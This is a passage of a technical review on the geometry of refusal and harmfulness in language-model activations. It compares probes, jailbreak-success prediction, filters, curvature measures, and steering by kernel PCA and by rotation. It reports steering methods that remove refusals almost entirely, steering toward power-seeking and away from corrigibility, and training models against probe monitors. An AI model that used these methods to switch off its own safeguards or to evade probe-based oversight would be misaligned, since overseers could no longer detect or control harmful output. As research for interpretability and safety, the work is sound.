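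A comparison also needs a control for keywords. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers that counted words and short phrases and never saw an activation. On prompts from the same sources, these reached 84–100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a request for instructions. Their probes, which were trained on activations, recognised only 8–37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes' accuracy rose to 83–100% on the two sets tested. The probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful requests in these collections.

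### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, an early comparison of linear and nonlinear probes, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request to get a model to comply. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts through five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They labelled each attempt by whether the model gave a harmful answer, so their probes learned to predict what the model did, not just whether the prompt was harmful.

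They balanced successful and failed attempts, trained the probes on 80% of the data, and tested them on the rest. All the probes used activations from the last token of the prompt. One was a logistic regression, another was an MLP with eight hidden units, and the most complex was a small transformer. With activations averaged over all layers, the probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

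Kirch and colleagues then tested whether the probes worked on unfamiliar attacks by holding out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Accuracy on the held-out attack was often worse than random guessing, and the mean was typically below 70%. Only a small share of probes exceeded 80%. Every type of probe transferred better on the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning. The nonlinear probes' generally poor transfer suggests that different attacks leave different traces in the activations, each of which could be linear. If all jailbreaks crossed a single curved boundary that linear probes missed, the nonlinear probes should have transferred well.

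The study's case for nonlinearity rests on two other results. MLP probes trained on one layer worked better on other layers than linear probes did. This result reflects how the signal changes with depth, and could occur even if the boundary within every layer were linear. Kirch and colleagues also steered the models with the probes, and reported that nonlinear probes changed compliance more, and more reliably, in both directions than linear probes did.

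However, the two kinds of steering differed in more than the shape of the probe. The researchers added the same vector to every activation when steering with the linear probe, but with the nonlinear probes they adjusted each activation step by step until the probe's score approached a target. They also tried more settings with the nonlinear probes. A linear probe can be used to reach a target score too, by moving each activation along $w$ as far as needed. Without a comparison to that method, the nonlinear probes' larger effect could come from adapting the size of the push to each activation rather than from curvature.

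### What kernel classifiers add to a refusal direction

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, compared flat and curved boundaries more directly. They built a filter that uses the model's activations to block harmful prompts. For every layer, the filter measures how far the last token's activation lies along a single refusal direction, found with Arditi and colleagues' method. They also trained RBF classifiers at eight token positions in every layer and kept the most accurate ones. A random forest of 50 small decision trees uses these measurements and the classifiers' outputs to classify each prompt as harmful or not.

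They chose RBF classifiers partly because of the UMAP results of Hildebrandt and colleagues. To see what the classifiers contributed, they also built one filter with only the refusal direction and another with linear SVMs in place of the RBF ones. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that still got a harmful answer), averaged over four sets of prompts and three models in each family.

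| Model family | No filter | Refusal direction only | Direction and linear SVMs | Direction and RBF SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17.6% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 31.0% | 26.7% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 45.5% | 35.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| All nine models | 31.4% | 23.4% | 15.5% | 13.0% |

Adding linear SVMs to the refusal direction lowered the average by about 8 points, and replacing them with RBF SVMs lowered it by another 2.5. Goren and colleagues conclude that nonlinear signals improve on a single refusal direction, which is true on average, but linear classifiers achieve most of the improvement. Much of what the single direction misses therefore seems to lie along other directions or at other token positions.

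The extra gain from the RBF kernel comes entirely from Qwen. For instance, one set of prompt-injection attacks succeeded against the 7B Qwen model 53% of the time with linear SVMs and 1% of the time with RBF SVMs. In Gemma the linear version did better, and in Llama the two were nearly equal. Across the 36 combinations of model and prompt set, the RBF version had the lower success rate in 16, the linear version in 11, and they tied in 9.

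Many of these differences are small enough to be noise. When Goren and colleagues varied the settings of the random forest on one attack set, the success rate had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points in the three models they tested. Several of the gaps in Qwen are much larger. But an attack success rate depends on the threshold as well as the boundary's shape, and each filter had its own threshold. Held-out AUCs for the linear and RBF classifiers would show whether the Qwen result comes from the boundary's curvature.

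The RBF classifiers can also fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. Without the refusal direction, they made the filter block every question in four harmless benchmarks on the 4B Gemma model, possibly because these questions lay far from all the training examples, where an RBF score approaches the constant $b$. The classifiers' harmless training prompts all came from Alpaca.

### Single probes and polytopes

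A 2026 comparison separated curvature from the number of boundaries. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers from ETH Zurich and Tübingen trained four detectors on the text that models produced, labelled as harmful or benign. The linear ones read the activation $h$ directly, and the nonlinear ones read $\phi(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh+e)$. Each type came as a single probe or as a set of 16, which flags a token if any one of them fires:

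$$\max_{k}\; \big(w_k^{\top}\phi(h)+b_k\big) > 0.$$

The benign region is then a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Even a linear polytope can separate classes that no single hyperplane can, because it has corners.

On the original models, the single linear probe and the nonlinear polytope distinguished harmful from benign text about equally well. This is the study's most direct evidence about the boundary between the two, and it shows no sign of curvature.

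The researchers mainly used the detectors to train models, by penalising activations on the harmful side. They measured the result with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer fulfils a harmful request. When they kept updating the detectors during training, Llama 3 8B ended at 0.22 with the linear probe and 0.05 with the nonlinear polytope. When they retrained the detectors from scratch after each step, the order reversed, with 0.10 for the linear probe and 0.22 for the polytope. In the full comparison, all four detectors gave similar trade-offs between safety and usefulness. In a parallel experiment on honesty, the linear polytope raised the score most, from 0.47 to 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the nonlinear polytope and 0.63 for the single linear probe.

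Linear probes could also still detect harmfulness after models were trained against a nonlinear detector. New linear probes reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87 on the two models trained against the polytope, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. These results concern harmful content, not refusal, since directional ablation had removed one model's refusals and the other model had never had safety training of this kind.

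### How well linear probes do

A nonlinear probe can improve little on a linear probe that makes almost no errors. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found a linear predictor of refusal that came close to this in the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They gave the model 108 sets of prompts, each with three wordings of the same message, and recorded which prompts it refused. A difference-in-means direction then predicted refusal on held-out prompts, with an AUC that first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996–0.998 in layers 50 to 55. In those layers, even a perfect nonlinear probe could correct the order of at most 0.4% of the pairs of refused and answered prompts.

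This result comes from one model and a narrow set of prompts. It is also partly a consequence of how language models work, because the model computes the score of each possible next token as a linear function of its final, normalised activation. If the model is about to begin with a refusal, this must be linearly readable by the end of the network. Xu and colleagues found that by layer 51 the activations of the last two prompt tokens already determined most of the choice of opening token. Their direction may therefore detect a decision that earlier layers have nearly completed. The result doesn't show whether the information behind that decision is linear in those earlier layers.

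Linear probes for harmfulness can also keep working after large changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained logistic regressions on four base models, without instruction training, and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Every test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data.

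On the base models, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On the later models, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos notes that a linear probe measures only the component along its weight vector $w$, so changes at right angles to $w$ do not affect its score. Directions for unrelated properties of the prompts turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the turn was not specific to safety.

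A probe of this kind does not necessarily detect refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-trained versions. Linear probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and their AUC did not systematically improve with further training. In all 18 pairs, however, the MLP blocks favoured refusal words over compliant ones more strongly after training when the prompt was harmful. Classifying harmful prompts better, whether with a linear or a nonlinear boundary, may therefore do little to explain how the model produces refusals.

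### Boundary shape or training data?

The base-model linear probes did much worse when Tsatsos tested them on a different collection, OR-Bench, which includes benign requests that sound harmful. Their AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and their margin over the text-only classifier shrank to as little as 0.03. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

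Part of this failure comes from where the boundary lies. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because scores on OR-Bench were lower overall. Moving the hyperplane without bending it would fix that. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers saw something similar when they trained a model against a fixed linear probe. The harmful and benign activations shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones to the benign side of the boundary, but the two groups stayed separable.

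Changing the threshold can't improve the AUC, however, so the probes were also ranking some OR-Bench prompts wrongly. The training data is the likelier explanation for much of this. The failures that Wang and colleagues found closely followed the phrasing of the prompts, and if a phrase appears almost only in the harmful examples, even a probe with a curved boundary can't learn from them that the phrase is irrelevant. Kirch and colleagues used probes with more flexible boundaries, which still failed on unfamiliar attacks. Some of the apparent errors on OR-Bench may also be disagreements with the labels, which came from automated moderation.

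But none of this rules out a curved boundary, since Tsatsos trained only linear probes, each on a single layer. A better test would be to train linear and nonlinear probes on alarming but benign prompts from several collections, then compare their AUCs on another collection. If both improved by the same amount, the problem would be the training data. If only the nonlinear probe improved, and did so across repeated training runs, that would be good evidence of a curved boundary. If neither improved, the layer might not contain the information. The Qwen2.5 models would be good ones to test first, because the RBF classifiers had their largest advantage on them.

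## Measured curvature, and steering that follows it

Comparing probes tests whether the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is flat, but the activations for each class could lie on a curved surface even if the boundary is flat. To look for such a surface, researchers compare the straight-line distance between two activations with the shortest distance along the surface, which is longer if the surface is curved.

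### The geodesic ratio

For two activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ at the same layer, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{geo}}(x_i,x_j)}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert},$$

where $d_{\text{geo}}$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. $R$ is 1 if the path is straight and larger if it bends. Both activations come from one layer, so $R$ says nothing about drift of the refusal direction between layers.

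The ends of a semicircle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line and $\pi$ apart along the arc, so $R=\pi/2\approx 1.57$. For two points a quarter of a circle apart, $R$ is only 1.11. The average over random pairs on the semicircle is about 1.08, so a curve can bend strongly and still have a low average $R$.

With real activations the surface is unknown, so the usual method is to build a network from the data. Each activation is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, each link is given its straight-line length, and the length of the shortest route through the links is taken as the geodesic distance. If $k$ is too large, some links cross the opening of the semicircle. If $k$ is large enough to link every pair directly, $R$ is exactly 1 whatever the shape.

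*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the smallest $k$ that keeps the network in one piece. This rule would fail if 500 harmful prompts formed one cluster and 500 harmless prompts formed another far away, so each class would need its own network. If the gap is wider than either cluster, each prompt's 499 nearest neighbours all belong to its own class. The network therefore stays in two pieces until $k$ reaches 500, and by then every pair within a class is directly linked.

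Sparse sampling can make the estimate of $R$ too low or too high. With only three points on the semicircle, at the ends and the middle, the route follows two straight lines instead of the arc, and $R$ falls from 1.57 to 1.41. In many dimensions, an overestimate is more likely. For example, if 2,000 points are drawn from a 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud and each is linked to its 100 nearest neighbours, two typical points are about 6.3 apart, too far for a direct link. The shortest route between them goes through a third point about 4.3 from each, so it is about 8.6 long and $R$ is nearly 1.4, even though the cloud is flat.

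Noise also lengthens routes. Suppose adjacent points are 0.1 apart along a straight line, and noise in other dimensions separates any two points by another 0.1 sideways. If each point links only to the points next to it, every step measures $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.14$, and $R$ again approaches 1.4 over long distances. A measured ratio therefore means little unless it is compared with the ratio for flat data with the same sample size, covariance and $k$.

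### The ratios in Curveball Steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, measured a ratio of this kind and then built a steering method that follows curved paths. They studied two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B at layer 10 and Phi-3.5-mini at layer 22. The concepts were four behaviours (self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility, meaning acceptance of being modified or shut down) and four tones (humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness). They did not test refusal or harmfulness.

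Instead of a neighbour network, they used variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an activation into a short code $z$ and then decode it back. They trained $M$ of them on the activations for each concept. If $J_m(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of decoder $m$, then

$$g(z)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} J_m(z)^{\top}J_m(z), \qquad \mathrm{d}s^2=\mathrm{d}z^{\top}g(z)\,\mathrm{d}z.$$

The matrix $g$ converts a small step $\mathrm{d}z$ in the code into the distance $\mathrm{d}s$ it covers in activation space, and adding up these distances along a path gives the path's length. To find the geodesic distance between two codes, they searched for the path that minimises a quantity closely related to length. They then divided the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the codes, for 500 random pairs in each of the four behaviours.

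Raval and colleagues report many ratios far above 1 and clear differences between concepts, such as corrigibility and power-seeking. They plot the distributions but do not report averages or compare layers.

These ratios are weak evidence of curvature because the two distances are in different units. The geodesic distance is in units of activation, and the straight-line distance is in units of the code. A decoder that multiplied every code by 3 would give a ratio of 3 for every pair, although its surface is flat. A decoder that stretched some directions more than others would give a spread of ratios, also without curvature. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would remove this problem. Even then, gaps in the data could raise the ratio, because averaging over decoders lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree.

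### Kernel PCA and the return to activation space

The steering method is based on kernel PCA, which performs PCA after adding products of the original coordinates. Raval and colleagues used the polynomial kernel $k(x,y)=(x^{\top}y+c)^p$, mostly with $c=1$ and $p$ equal to 2 or 3. For activations with two coordinates and $p=2$,

$$(x^{\top}y+1)^2=\Phi(x)^{\top}\Phi(y),\qquad \Phi(x)=\big(x_1^2,\;x_2^2,\;\sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\;\sqrt2\,x_1,\;\sqrt2\,x_2,\;1\big).$$

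A ring of harmful prompts around a disc of harmless ones becomes easy to separate here, because $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is a linear function of $\Phi(x)$. The kernel gives the inner products directly, so the method doesn't need to compute $\Phi(x)$, which would have millions of entries for a real activation.

The method computes the kernel between every pair of training activations, centres the resulting matrix, and finds its leading eigenvectors $a^{(j)}$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. With $\tilde k$ for the centred kernel, an activation's new coordinates are

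$$\varphi_j(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}}\sum_i a_i^{(j)}\,\tilde k(x,x_i).$$

Raval and colleagues kept 20 of these coordinates. They applied difference in means in this new space, taking $u$ as the unit vector from one class's average to the other's.

Getting back is harder, since most points in the new space correspond to no activation at all. They used an approximate return map $\psi$, and added back whatever part of the activation the round trip loses. The complete change is

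$$x' = x+\psi\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha u\big)-\psi\big(\varphi(x)\big).$$

The step $\alpha u$ is the same for every activation in the new space, but after the return its length and direction depend on where the activation started. For synthetic data, the return map was a weighted average of the training activations,

$$\psi(z)=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-\varphi(x_i)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

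and for language models it was a regression fitted to the training data.

### Synthetic spheres

To control curvature, Raval and colleagues placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. The sphere's radius was $10/\kappa$, and they varied the curvature setting $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 20. They steered points from one class towards the other at strengths up to 20. Below $\kappa=2$, Curveball and ordinary linear steering did about equally well. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data, and above 10, Curveball's deviation was about a third of linear steering's. Curveball approached the target class at least as well as linear steering in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and strength.

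This experiment changed the sphere's size along with its curvature. A sphere with $\kappa=20$ is 200 times smaller than one with $\kappa=0.1$, so a push of the same length is 200 times larger relative to the data. A long enough straight push would also carry points out of a small flat cloud. Curveball can't overshoot far, because its return map averages training points and can't produce anything far outside them. The comparison would have been cleaner if the linear push had shrunk with the sphere.

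### Results on language models

For the behaviours, Raval and colleagues measured the probability that the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour in a two-option question. For the tones, another model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the increase in each measure over the unsteered model.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
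|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviours, but in only three of the eight on tones, where it did worse in four and tied in one. On Llama, it was far worse than linear steering at producing rudeness. Linear steering barely changed Phi's answers on any behaviour, which suggests that its layer or direction was poorly chosen as much as it suggests a curved surface.

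Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to Curveball's ability to adapt to each activation. When they clustered the activations for corrigibility, the best steering direction differed from cluster to cluster, and Curveball's own directions also fell into groups. But several flat clusters in different places would produce the same pattern.

The length of the push may matter more than its direction. The researchers compared the length of Curveball's push for each activation with the distance to its paired example in the other class. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, the three concepts where Curveball clearly won on Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball lost, and at most 0.14 for the tones. A linear method that varied the length of its push might achieve much of the same gain. Running the same procedure with $p=1$, which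 reduces kernel PCA to ordinary PCA, would also help by isolating the kernel's contribution.

The study also can't show that curvature predicts the benefit in language models, because it measured ratios only for the four behaviours. Among the behaviours, Curveball's only loss was on corrigibility with Llama, and its largest win was on corrigibility with Phi.

### When curved and straight paths differ

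In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) directly tested the link between the ratio and the benefit for personas. They gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician. For each persona, they averaged the activations over 40 questions and subtracted the average for a neutral prompt. They did not test refusal or harmfulness.

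They then built a neighbour network with an extra adjustment that lengthens steps in directions in which nearby personas rarely differ, relative to steps in common directions. Across 50,000 random pairs per model, the most common ratios were 1.15 to 1.25. About 60% of pairs exceeded 1.2, and a quarter exceeded 1.5.

Because of this adjustment, the ratios mix curvature with uneven variance, so a flat cloud that is wider in some directions than in others would not score 1. Sparse sampling may also distort the ratios. The personas vary along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, and each was linked to about 75 to 115 others, so the flat Gaussian cloud that scored nearly 1.4 is a close match in size and dimension. Xu and colleagues found that a different measure, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, still varied between types of persona when they compared regions of equal density, but this doesn't show how much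 of the ratio comes from curvature.

Their best evidence for a curved shape comes from behaviour. They tested how often a distance measure correctly identified which of two personas behaved more like a third, where chance is 50%. Straight-line distance was right 61–62% of the time, compared with 64–66% for routes through an ordinary network without the adjustment for rare directions, and 66–68% with it. Following the data therefore helps a little even when the link lengths don't account for uneven variance.

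The ratio predicted where a curved path would be useful. Xu and colleagues moved the models from one persona to another in ten steps, either in a straight line or along a smoothed route through the network. They scored how consistent each intermediate persona's answers were. For pairs in the top quarter of ratios, the curved path scored 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the model, and the straight path scored 0.53 to 0.58. Human raters rated the naturalness of dialogues from these pairs 3.91 out of 5 for the curved path and 3.18 for the straight one. For pairs in the bottom quarter, the ratings were 3.72 and 3.65.

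Both paths start and end at the same two personas, so these gains are at the points in between. Steering for refusal usually aims to make the model either refuse or comply, so a bad midpoint would matter only if the steering stopped partway.

### Matching the shape of activations to the shape of outputs

Intermediate points matter most for concepts with a natural order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the model's layer 28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Both curves were loops for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.

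Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Part of this difference comes from the method, because both curves pass through the answers in the same known order, so distances along both tend to grow with the number of steps between two answers.

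Steering gave stronger evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Across the four tasks, outputs from straight-line steering were about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those from steering along the curve.

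The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths matched the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. So for these concepts, curvature in the activations affects what the model does.

Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal or harmfulness, but they name refusal as future work. Refusal would be hard to study the same way, because there is no agreed sequence of answers between refusing and complying, and a refusal is a whole reply rather than one word. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) drops the need to label each prompt when learning the shape, but it still needs a small fixed set of answer words, such as the seven weekdays, to compare outputs.

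### Refusal itself

No published study appears to have measured the curvature of refusal clusters directly. It can't be read from UMAP plots, because the algorithm itself pulls neighbouring points together. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related geometric measurement, the number of dimensions that a prompt's tokens occupy at each layer, to detect malicious prompts with 90–95% accuracy. But this describes the tokens within a single prompt, and measuring a cluster's curvature would require comparing the positions of many prompts.

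Results for other concepts don't settle how much curvature to expect for refusal. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found substantial curvature in how models represent the mean of a distribution of numbers, even where that mean was easy to read locally. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used neighbour networks to study emotions in two models and found only modest curvature, which a linear description approximated well. Emotions may be the closer comparison for refusal because, unlike the days of the week, they have no fixed sequence.

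*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) found that a learned nonlinear map changed refusal about as much as strong linear baselines did, and far more than the same approach restricted to a linear map. A curved surface could explain this, but testing that directly would require computing $R$ separately for refused and answered prompts, then comparing each result with those for flat artificial data and for an equal number of prompts on an unrelated subject.

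## The mathematics of rotating an activation

Curveball Steering estimates a curved surface from the activations and then moves along it. Rotation methods also move activations along a curve, but they do not need to estimate its shape, because it is always an arc of a circle whose points are equally far from the origin. The activation changes direction but keeps its norm. The formulas show why a successful rotation does not imply that the model represents refusal in a curved way.

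Let $h=(3,4,12)$ be the example activation throughout. The first number is the coordinate along the refusal direction (axis 1), and the second is the coordinate along another direction at right angles to it (axis 2). The third stands for all the remaining coordinates, of which a real model has thousands. The norm of $h$ is $\sqrt{9+16+144}=13$.

### Reflection with a learned angle

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, wanted to steer models towards truthful, unbiased and non-toxic answers without changing the norms of their activations. They did not test refusal. For each layer they edit, they train a linear probe with weight vector $w$ and no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. If the probe classifies an activation $a$ as undesirable, the method reflects it across that boundary:

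$$\dot a = \left(I-\frac{2ww^{\top}}{w^{\top}w}\right)a.$$

The reflection reverses the component along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the norm. If $w$ points opposite to axis 1, then $h$ is on the undesirable side, and its reflection is $(-3,4,12)$.

A small neural network then reads the activation and predicts how far to turn it, as an angle $\gamma_1$ between 0° and 180°. If $\gamma_2$ is the angle between $a$ and its reflection, the final activation is

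$$\hat a = \frac{a\,\sin(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)+\dot a\,\sin\gamma_1}{\sin\gamma_2}.$$

Setting $\gamma_1=0$ leaves $a$ unchanged, and setting $\gamma_1=\gamma_2$ gives the reflection. For $h$, $\gamma_2$ is about 26.7°. Rotating by half that angle would put the activation on the boundary, at about $(0,4.11,12.33)$, and a predicted angle above 26.7° would rotate it past its reflection.

Pham and Nguyen train the network on pairs of good and bad answers to the same question. It learns to predict the angle between the two activations, or zero for an activation that is already desirable. This assumes that the good activation lies in the plane containing the bad one and its reflection. Two answers normally also differ in many directions outside that plane, so the method rotates the activation by the full angle in a plane that contains only part of the difference. The result usually lies further along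 $w$ than the good activation does.

That larger push seems to matter. On TruthfulQA, Pham and Nguyen raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 2 from 29.6% to 51.8% with the full method, but only to 30.1% with reflection alone. Both versions preserve the norm, so norm preservation cannot explain the gain. The network could in principle adapt the angle to classes with a curved shape. The experiment does not show that it did, because it compared the network with plain reflection and not with one well-chosen angle for all activations.

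### A fixed plane for refusal

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) applies rotation to refusal and drops the trained components. It uses a single steering plane for all prompts and layers.

To find it, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the last token's activation after each normalisation step, which gives two measurements per layer. At each of these points $i$ they compute a difference in means, $d^{(i)}$. The first axis of the plane comes from the candidate $d$ that has the highest average cosine similarity to all the others. For the second axis, they apply PCA to the candidates and take the first principal component, $p$. They then remove from $p$ whatever lies along the first axis:

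$$b_1=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},\qquad b_2=\frac{p-(p^{\top}b_1)\,b_1}{\lVert p-(p^{\top}b_1)\,b_1\rVert}.$$

The PCA runs on one candidate refusal direction per measurement point, not on the prompts, so it finds the main way the refusal direction changes with depth. If the candidates were all parallel, removing their components along $b_1$ would leave nothing to define a second axis. The plane therefore exists only because the estimated refusal direction turns from layer to layer, which can happen even with flat boundaries.

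In Qwen2.5-7B, the candidate directions move smoothly across the plane as depth increases. Some smoothness is expected because each block adds to the same residual stream, so measurements from neighbouring layers share most of their content. Vu and Nguyen mostly treat this change in direction as variation in how well each layer's estimate matches one true direction.

They also considered using a different plane for each activation, spanned by that activation and the refusal direction. They decided against it because such a plane could contain other strong features and because computing one for every token is slower.

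### Turning by an angle or to an angle

Put the two axes side by side as the columns of a matrix $B=[b_1\;b_2]$. Then $B^{\top}h$ gives the two coordinates of $h$ in the steering plane, and $BB^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane. Offset rotation turns that part by an angle $\phi$ and keeps the rest:

$$h'=(I-BB^{\top})\,h+B\begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi&-\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi&\cos\phi\end{pmatrix}B^{\top}h.$$

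A turn of 90° takes coordinates $(c_1,c_2)$ to $(-c_2,c_1)$, so $h=(3,4,12)$ becomes $(-4,3,12)$, again with norm 13.

In practice, Vu and Nguyen use target-angle rotation, which brings every activation to the same angle $\theta$, measured from $b_1$. The in-plane part of $h$ starts at 53.1°, so a target of 90° requires a turn of 36.9°. There is no need to calculate the starting angle, though. The result must have the same length in the plane as before and point along $\theta$, which gives

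$$h'=h-BB^{\top}h+\lVert BB^{\top}h\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1+\sin\theta\; b_2).$$

The in-plane part of $h$ has length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so a target of 90° produces $(0,5,12)$.

Target-angle rotation can send different activations to the same point, whereas offset rotation keeps them distinct. Take a second activation, $(-5,0,12)$, which lies on the other side of the origin along the refusal direction. Its in-plane length is also 5, so target-angle rotation sends it to $(0,5,12)$ as well. The result contains no information about which of the two activations it came from. Offset rotation by 90° sends the second activation to $(0,-5,12)$ instead, and rotating both results back by 90° recovers the originals.

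Target-angle rotation therefore rotates each activation, but the map as a whole is not a rotation, because within the plane it erases the angle and keeps only the length. Ablation also loses information. It erases the coordinate along axis 1, so it maps $(3,4,12)$ and $(-5,4,12)$ to the same point.

Vu and Nguyen reduce the merging with an adaptive mask, which limits rotation to activations with a positive coordinate along the refusal direction:

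$$h'=h+m(h)\Big(\lVert BB^{\top}h\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1+\sin\theta\; b_2)-BB^{\top}h\Big),\qquad m(h)=\max\big(0,\,\mathrm{sign}(b_1^{\top}h)\big).$$

The mask is 1 for $(3,4,12)$, which still goes to $(0,5,12)$, and 0 for $(-5,0,12)$, which is unchanged. Different activations on the same side can still end up at the same point, as $(3,4,12)$ and $(4,3,12)$ both do at $(0,5,12)$.

The mask also introduces a jump at zero. With a target of 180°, $(0.1,5,12)$ moves to about $(-5,0,12)$, while the nearby point $(-0.1,5,12)$ does not move.

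Using zero as the threshold needs support from data because a coordinate of zero need not mean "no refusal", which is also why Marshall and colleagues questioned ablation. Vu and Nguyen found that harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B have projections of opposite sign on each layer's own refusal direction. However, the mask uses one direction for all layers. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) projected the same model's activations onto one direction and found that both classes lay near zero in the early layers, where the mask would therefore depend little on whether a prompt is harmful.

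### Does the target-angle formula preserve the norm?

Dang and Ngo's method applies offset rotation only in layers where the averages of the two classes have opposite signs along the refusal direction. They rejected the target-angle formula because, according to their Proposition 1, it does not preserve the norm.

The proof considers a target of 0° and assumes that the formula should then leave every activation unchanged. It correctly shows that the formula changes any activation whose in-plane part does not already point along $b_1$. It then concludes that the norm changes too, but a vector can change without changing length. For example, with a target of 0°, the formula turns $(3,4,12)$ into $(5,0,12)$, and both have norm 13.

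The same is true for every activation and every angle. The part of $h$ outside the plane is perpendicular to both axes, so by Pythagoras

$$\lVert h'\rVert^2=\lVert h-BB^{\top}h\rVert^2+\lVert BB^{\top}h\rVert^2(\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta)=\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The adaptive version also preserves the norm, because its mask is always 0 or 1. In a real program, rounding errors or axes that are not quite perpendicular could change the norm, but the proposition is a claim about the formula, and that claim is false.

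The mistake comes from reading the target angle as an offset. An offset of 0° leaves the activation where it is, while a target of 0° points it along the refusal direction. The same mistake affects an experiment that Dang and Ngo present as evidence for the proposition. They ran both formulas in the same layers of three models, using the same angle value, which they had chosen because it worked best with offset rotation. The models still refused 97–98% of harmful prompts with the target-angle formula, and refused none with offset rotation.

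Dang and Ngo attribute the gap to norm preservation, but the same angle produces a different edit under each formula. At 90°, the target-angle formula leaves $h$ with a refusal coordinate of 0, and the offset formula leaves it with −4. A fair comparison would use the best angle for each formula. Their main experiments did use the best angle for each method, and the masked target-angle version, applied in all layers, reduced refusals to 1% or less in all eight models.

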